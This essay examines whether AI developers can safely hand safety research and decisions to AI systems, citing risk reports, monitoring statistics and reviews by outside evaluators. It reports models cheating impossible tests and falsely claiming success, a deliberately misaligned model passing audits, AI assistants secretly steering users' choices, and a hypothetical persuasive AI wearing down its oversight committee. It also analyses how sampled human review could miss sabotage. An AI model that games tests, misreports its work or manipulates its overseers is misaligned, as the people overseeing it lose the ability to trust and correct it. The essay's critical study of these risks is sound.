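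Good evidence already shows that AI models misreport their work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. Developers have since replaced both models. These failures were easy to find because the tasks were impossible by design, so they can't show how many false claims get past reviewers when nobody knows the answer.

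Developers could ask an AI to pick out the few studies that matter most, so that people can read them closely. But those people would then be relying on the AI's judgment of which studies matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more ambitious version, in which an AI carries out a few new studies designed to capture what a whole body of research has found. A different AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much the new studies had captured. That would make the evidence easier to check, but if the original research was wrong, new studies that captured it faithfully would be wrong as well.

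A shared assumption can also become false without warning. If a hundred studies depend on the assumption that a model can't interfere with its own training, and the next model learns to do so, all of their conclusions may be invalid for that model.

Bowkis and colleagues make a strong case that these errors are possible, but they don't measure how common the errors are or show that AI research contains more of them than human research. AI could also remove some errors, for example by repeating every important experiment, which human scientists seldom have time to do. One of the paper's proposals would help settle the matter. An AI would hide mistakes in a collection of research, and people working with other AIs would try to find them. If they found nearly all the mistakes, including kinds nobody had warned them about, the paper's argument would be much weaker.

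### Whether early mistakes shrink or grow

Greenblatt can accept serious mistakes from the first AI researchers because he expects them to find and repair many of those mistakes. Suppose each generation of AI has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw, and a developer goes through ten generations. If nobody repairs any flaws, the chance that all ten generations are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the AIs notice and repair 80% of the flaws before building the next generation, the chance of a lasting flaw falls to 1% per generation, and the chance of ten sound generations rises to about 90%.

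Greenblatt's plan depends most on the repair rate. An AI can probably find a bug in its code, but if it is wrong about what counts as good evidence of safety, it will judge its successor by the same bad standard and may make the fault worse while believing that it has improved things. The plan needs AIs that are good at noticing this second kind of mistake, but that is the skill people are least able to train or test.

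Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, took a more hopeful view in *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (January 2026). He pointed to automated audits in which Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less than older ones. He also argued that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. This is a smaller task, and a model of that ability would be easier to study than a much more capable one.

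One reply is that a good audit score may be weak evidence that a model is aligned. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard tests recently failed to distinguish "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic deliberately trained to be misaligned, from models in normal use. If a misaligned model can score as well as the others, falling rates of misbehaviour are much weaker evidence of progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree".

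Another reply is that a model no better than its developers can still do work they can't check, because they can't reliably check each other's work on these questions either. Bowkis and colleagues say there has been minimal progress in training models for hard-to-supervise tasks, citing an earlier essay by Leike. Leike may still be right that the problem is solvable, but a developer that wants to rely on a model next year needs evidence about that model, and optimism about the field provides very little.

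### How far the handover has gone

Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divide the handover into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The handover of the work is well advanced. Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. Claude "leads" when a person makes a general request, Claude does most of the task, and people supervise and approve the result.

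People review very little of this activity directly. On one Anthropic platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, or one or two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 records, or roughly one in every one to two million of all records.

A small sample can be enough to detect a common problem, but it can easily miss a rarer one. Suppose an agent's sabotage appears in 1,000 of the 100,000 flagged records. If people picked 50 of the flagged records at random, they would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the sabotage that week. Good filters would improve their chances by moving the worst cases to the top, but bad filters could remove those cases entirely, and the people reading the 50 records that remained would have no way of knowing. Anthropic has said that it did not test the summarising and human review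 steps extensively.

Human review can also be too slow. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If an emergency produced 5,000 flags and people still reviewed only 50 a week, the review would take nearly two years. They could surely work faster, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

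People still make the big decisions, such as whether to release a model, so no developer has yet deferred completely to AI. But AI agents now produce much of the material that the decision-makers see, including the tests and the analysis of the results. An executive who approves a release based on an AI-written summary has partly deferred to that AI, even if the company's rules assign the decision to the executive.

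*Types of Handoff to AIs* describes an imagined future where this could lead. A superintelligent system must obey a human oversight committee, but whenever the committee objects to one of the system's plans, the system patiently explains why the objection is mistaken, and the members end up agreeing. Eventually they approve a complex treaty with China without objecting, because objecting has only ever wasted time. The committee may be right every time it gives in, but nobody could distinguish it from a committee worn down by a persuasive and untrustworthy system.

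Some evidence suggests that people already defer to AI too easily. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which people's AI assistants had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the people chose that option 86% of the time. We can't tell from this figure alone how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it is high enough to raise doubts about whether human approval is an effective check.

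Developers could test decision-makers directly by slipping deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many they reject. Airport security staff already face a similar test when images of fictitious weapons appear on their X-ray screens. If executives rejected only 30% of the flawed proposals, their approval would add little to the AI's recommendation. The test would cover only the flaws that somebody thought to plant, but it would be much better evidence than a job title that an executive can catch flaws. No company has published such a test.

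### The evidence behind developers' decisions

Developers increasingly publish reports explaining why they think the risks from a model are acceptable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed one of the first in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic argued that there was a "very low but not negligible" risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would take actions of its own that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. This was a kind of overall safety assessment, but nobody can compare it with a confidence threshold because it has no number. "Very low" could describe a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and a release might be reasonable at the lower risk but reckless at the higher one.

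In 2026 Anthropic also surveyed its own staff and reported the results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. Bowkis and colleagues cite this survey as an example of how a company can assemble a safety assessment implicitly, by collecting researchers' opinions. These opinions are useful because staff who use a model every day know things about it that no test measures. But they have all seen much of the same evidence, and they work for a company that wants to release the model.

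Anthropic let METR read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear. But METR did not think the company's February 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research adequately supported its conclusion. That report also relied on a staff survey, which METR considered little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the wording and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of giving calibrated answers.

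The size of a sample matters even if everyone in it agrees. Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague, and all of them say no. With 95% confidence, the company can conclude only that fewer than 14% of its researchers would say yes. Surveying every researcher would remove this uncertainty, but they could all still be wrong about the model.

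Outsiders usually can't examine the evidence themselves. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on material Anthropic hadn't published, including the survey, internal tests, and its monitoring for signs of faster progress. A reader who accepts the conclusion is trusting Anthropic or METR's view of Anthropic, much as Goldman's novice relies on one expert to assess another.

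METR's most extensive review so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 5, 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic gave METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the review.

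The reason for the redactions may well be sincere, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could make everyone less safe. But readers can't check the redacted reasoning, so they have to decide how much to trust METR. Its independence counts in its favour, as does its willingness to criticise the company that gave it access, for example by saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. However, it can assess only what a company agrees to show it. A second evaluator with the same access would be useful, especially if it reached its conclusions before seeing METR's.

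Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes a large enough acceleration or expects one. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic said on November 2, in a filing for its planned share sale, that it might soon meet this threshold. In an amendment on November 10, it said that it had. It based this on a forecast that nobody can check yet, drawn from its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

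That was reasonable, because the forecast led to more caution. If it is wrong, Anthropic will have applied some precautions too early, but waiting for proof might have meant applying them too late. An equally uncertain forecast that a model will be safe deserves less weight, because acting on it could do irreversible harm. Developers can accept weak evidence for slowing down and still require strong evidence for going ahead without being inconsistent.

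*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

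The news report gives no count beyond "many", and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But a company that cites its staff's reassuring opinions as evidence can't dismiss their alarming ones. A survey written by an outside body, with answers that managers can't trace to individuals, would be better evidence than either the company's small sample or the news report.

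According to Axios, employees are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't avoid the problem of deference. A model inside the company can still write code, run experiments and help assess the next model, and Bowkis and colleagues expect an undetected error to do the most damage in this kind of work. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

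### When there is no time

Greenblatt says that deferring in a hurry poses huge risks and that gaining more time would be much better. But he argues that developers may not get more time, and that deferring to a model only just capable enough is then probably the best choice left. If time is very short, he thinks it could even make sense to defer to AIs that are probably scheming. In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, he writes that giving up control may well be right when there is a serious chance of scheming, because the alternatives are worse.

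The threshold formula supports part of this. Suppose a trustworthy AI would give the world a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and an untrustworthy one a 20% chance. If careful work under human control would give an 80% chance, deferring to the AI could gain 10 points or lose 60, so developers need to be about 86% sure that the AI is trustworthy. Now suppose a reckless rival is about to release something dangerous, and staying in control would give only a 40% chance. Deferring could then gain 50 points or lose 20, and the threshold drops to 29%. Developers who are 50% sure that the AI is trustworthy should keep control in the first case and defer in the second.

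The evidence about the AI is the same in both cases, so lack of time can justify deferring to it but not believing that it is trustworthy. In the second case, deferring gives a 55% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is better than 40% but still terrible. A developer in that position should say that it is taking a desperate gamble. It should not announce that its model is safe, because having a bad fallback is not evidence of safety.

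The argument also depends on how bad the fallback is, and developers have reasons to exaggerate this. Each can cite pressure from the others. Suppose two companies would each have the 80% chance if neither hurried, but each expects the other to hurry, which lowers its own chance to 40%. Both then defer to their models and get 55%. Each company reasoned correctly from what it expected the other to do, but together they created the shortage of time that each faced, and both ended up worse off than if they had agreed to wait.

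Some of the pressure comes from efficiency. Anthropic reports that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a person to respond. Without the waiting, this work would go five times as fast. That is a lot of speed to give up, but a company can choose to keep people involved anyway, so one that removes them to work faster can't say that it had no alternative.

At the last moment, deferring to a poorly understood model might be the least bad option for an AI developer. Whether the developer is to blame for having to make that choice depends on what it did earlier, for instance whether it tried to agree on a pause with its rivals, tested its models when it had time, and kept the ability to reverse decisions. Similarly, a surgeon is right to operate without the usual tests on a patient who is bleeding to death, but the emergency doesn't excuse the hospital if the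 patient is bleeding because it put off a routine operation for months to save money.

Most of the people who bear the risk also do not choose it. Unlike a patient, who can usually refuse an operation, people outside a few companies cannot refuse the release of a dangerous AI. Governments therefore have a reason to see the evidence before the last moment and judge for themselves whether a company is really out of time. Greenblatt imagines company leaders who would prefer a 90% chance of building a superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of an AI takeover, to a 20% chance of building it with no risk. Such leaders might well say they had no time to wait because they were unwilling to let someone else build it first.
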